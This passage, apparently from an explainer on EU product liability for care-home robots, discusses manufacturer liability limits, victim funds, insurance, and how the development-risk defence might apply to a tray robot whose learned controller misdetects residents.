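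Another objection is that users may take less care if the manufacturer pays, but the home still has duties under national law and may have to reimburse part of the compensation. Start-ups have a stronger objection. The directive doesn't allow a ceiling on liability, so one faulty update across a fleet could bankrupt a small company and leave it unable to compensate victims. Member states may set up funds for victims in such cases, but they don't have to. Requiring manufacturers to carry insurance, as Korea requires of those who operate outdoor robots, would be more dependable.

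The directive also limits manufacturers' liability. It does not make them liable when a robot injures someone without being defective, and claims generally expire ten years after the robot reaches the market. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the robot.

It is hard to predict how courts will apply that last defence to learned controllers. Suppose the tray robot hits a resident because its controller detects walking frames and not people. The manufacturer might argue that no existing method could have revealed this error. The resident could answer that a test with people who don't use walking frames would have revealed it in an afternoon. Her answer is convincing for such a simple error, but less so for one that depends on a rare combination of light, clothing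 and posture. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it, and robots that work among frail people would be a reasonable first choice.
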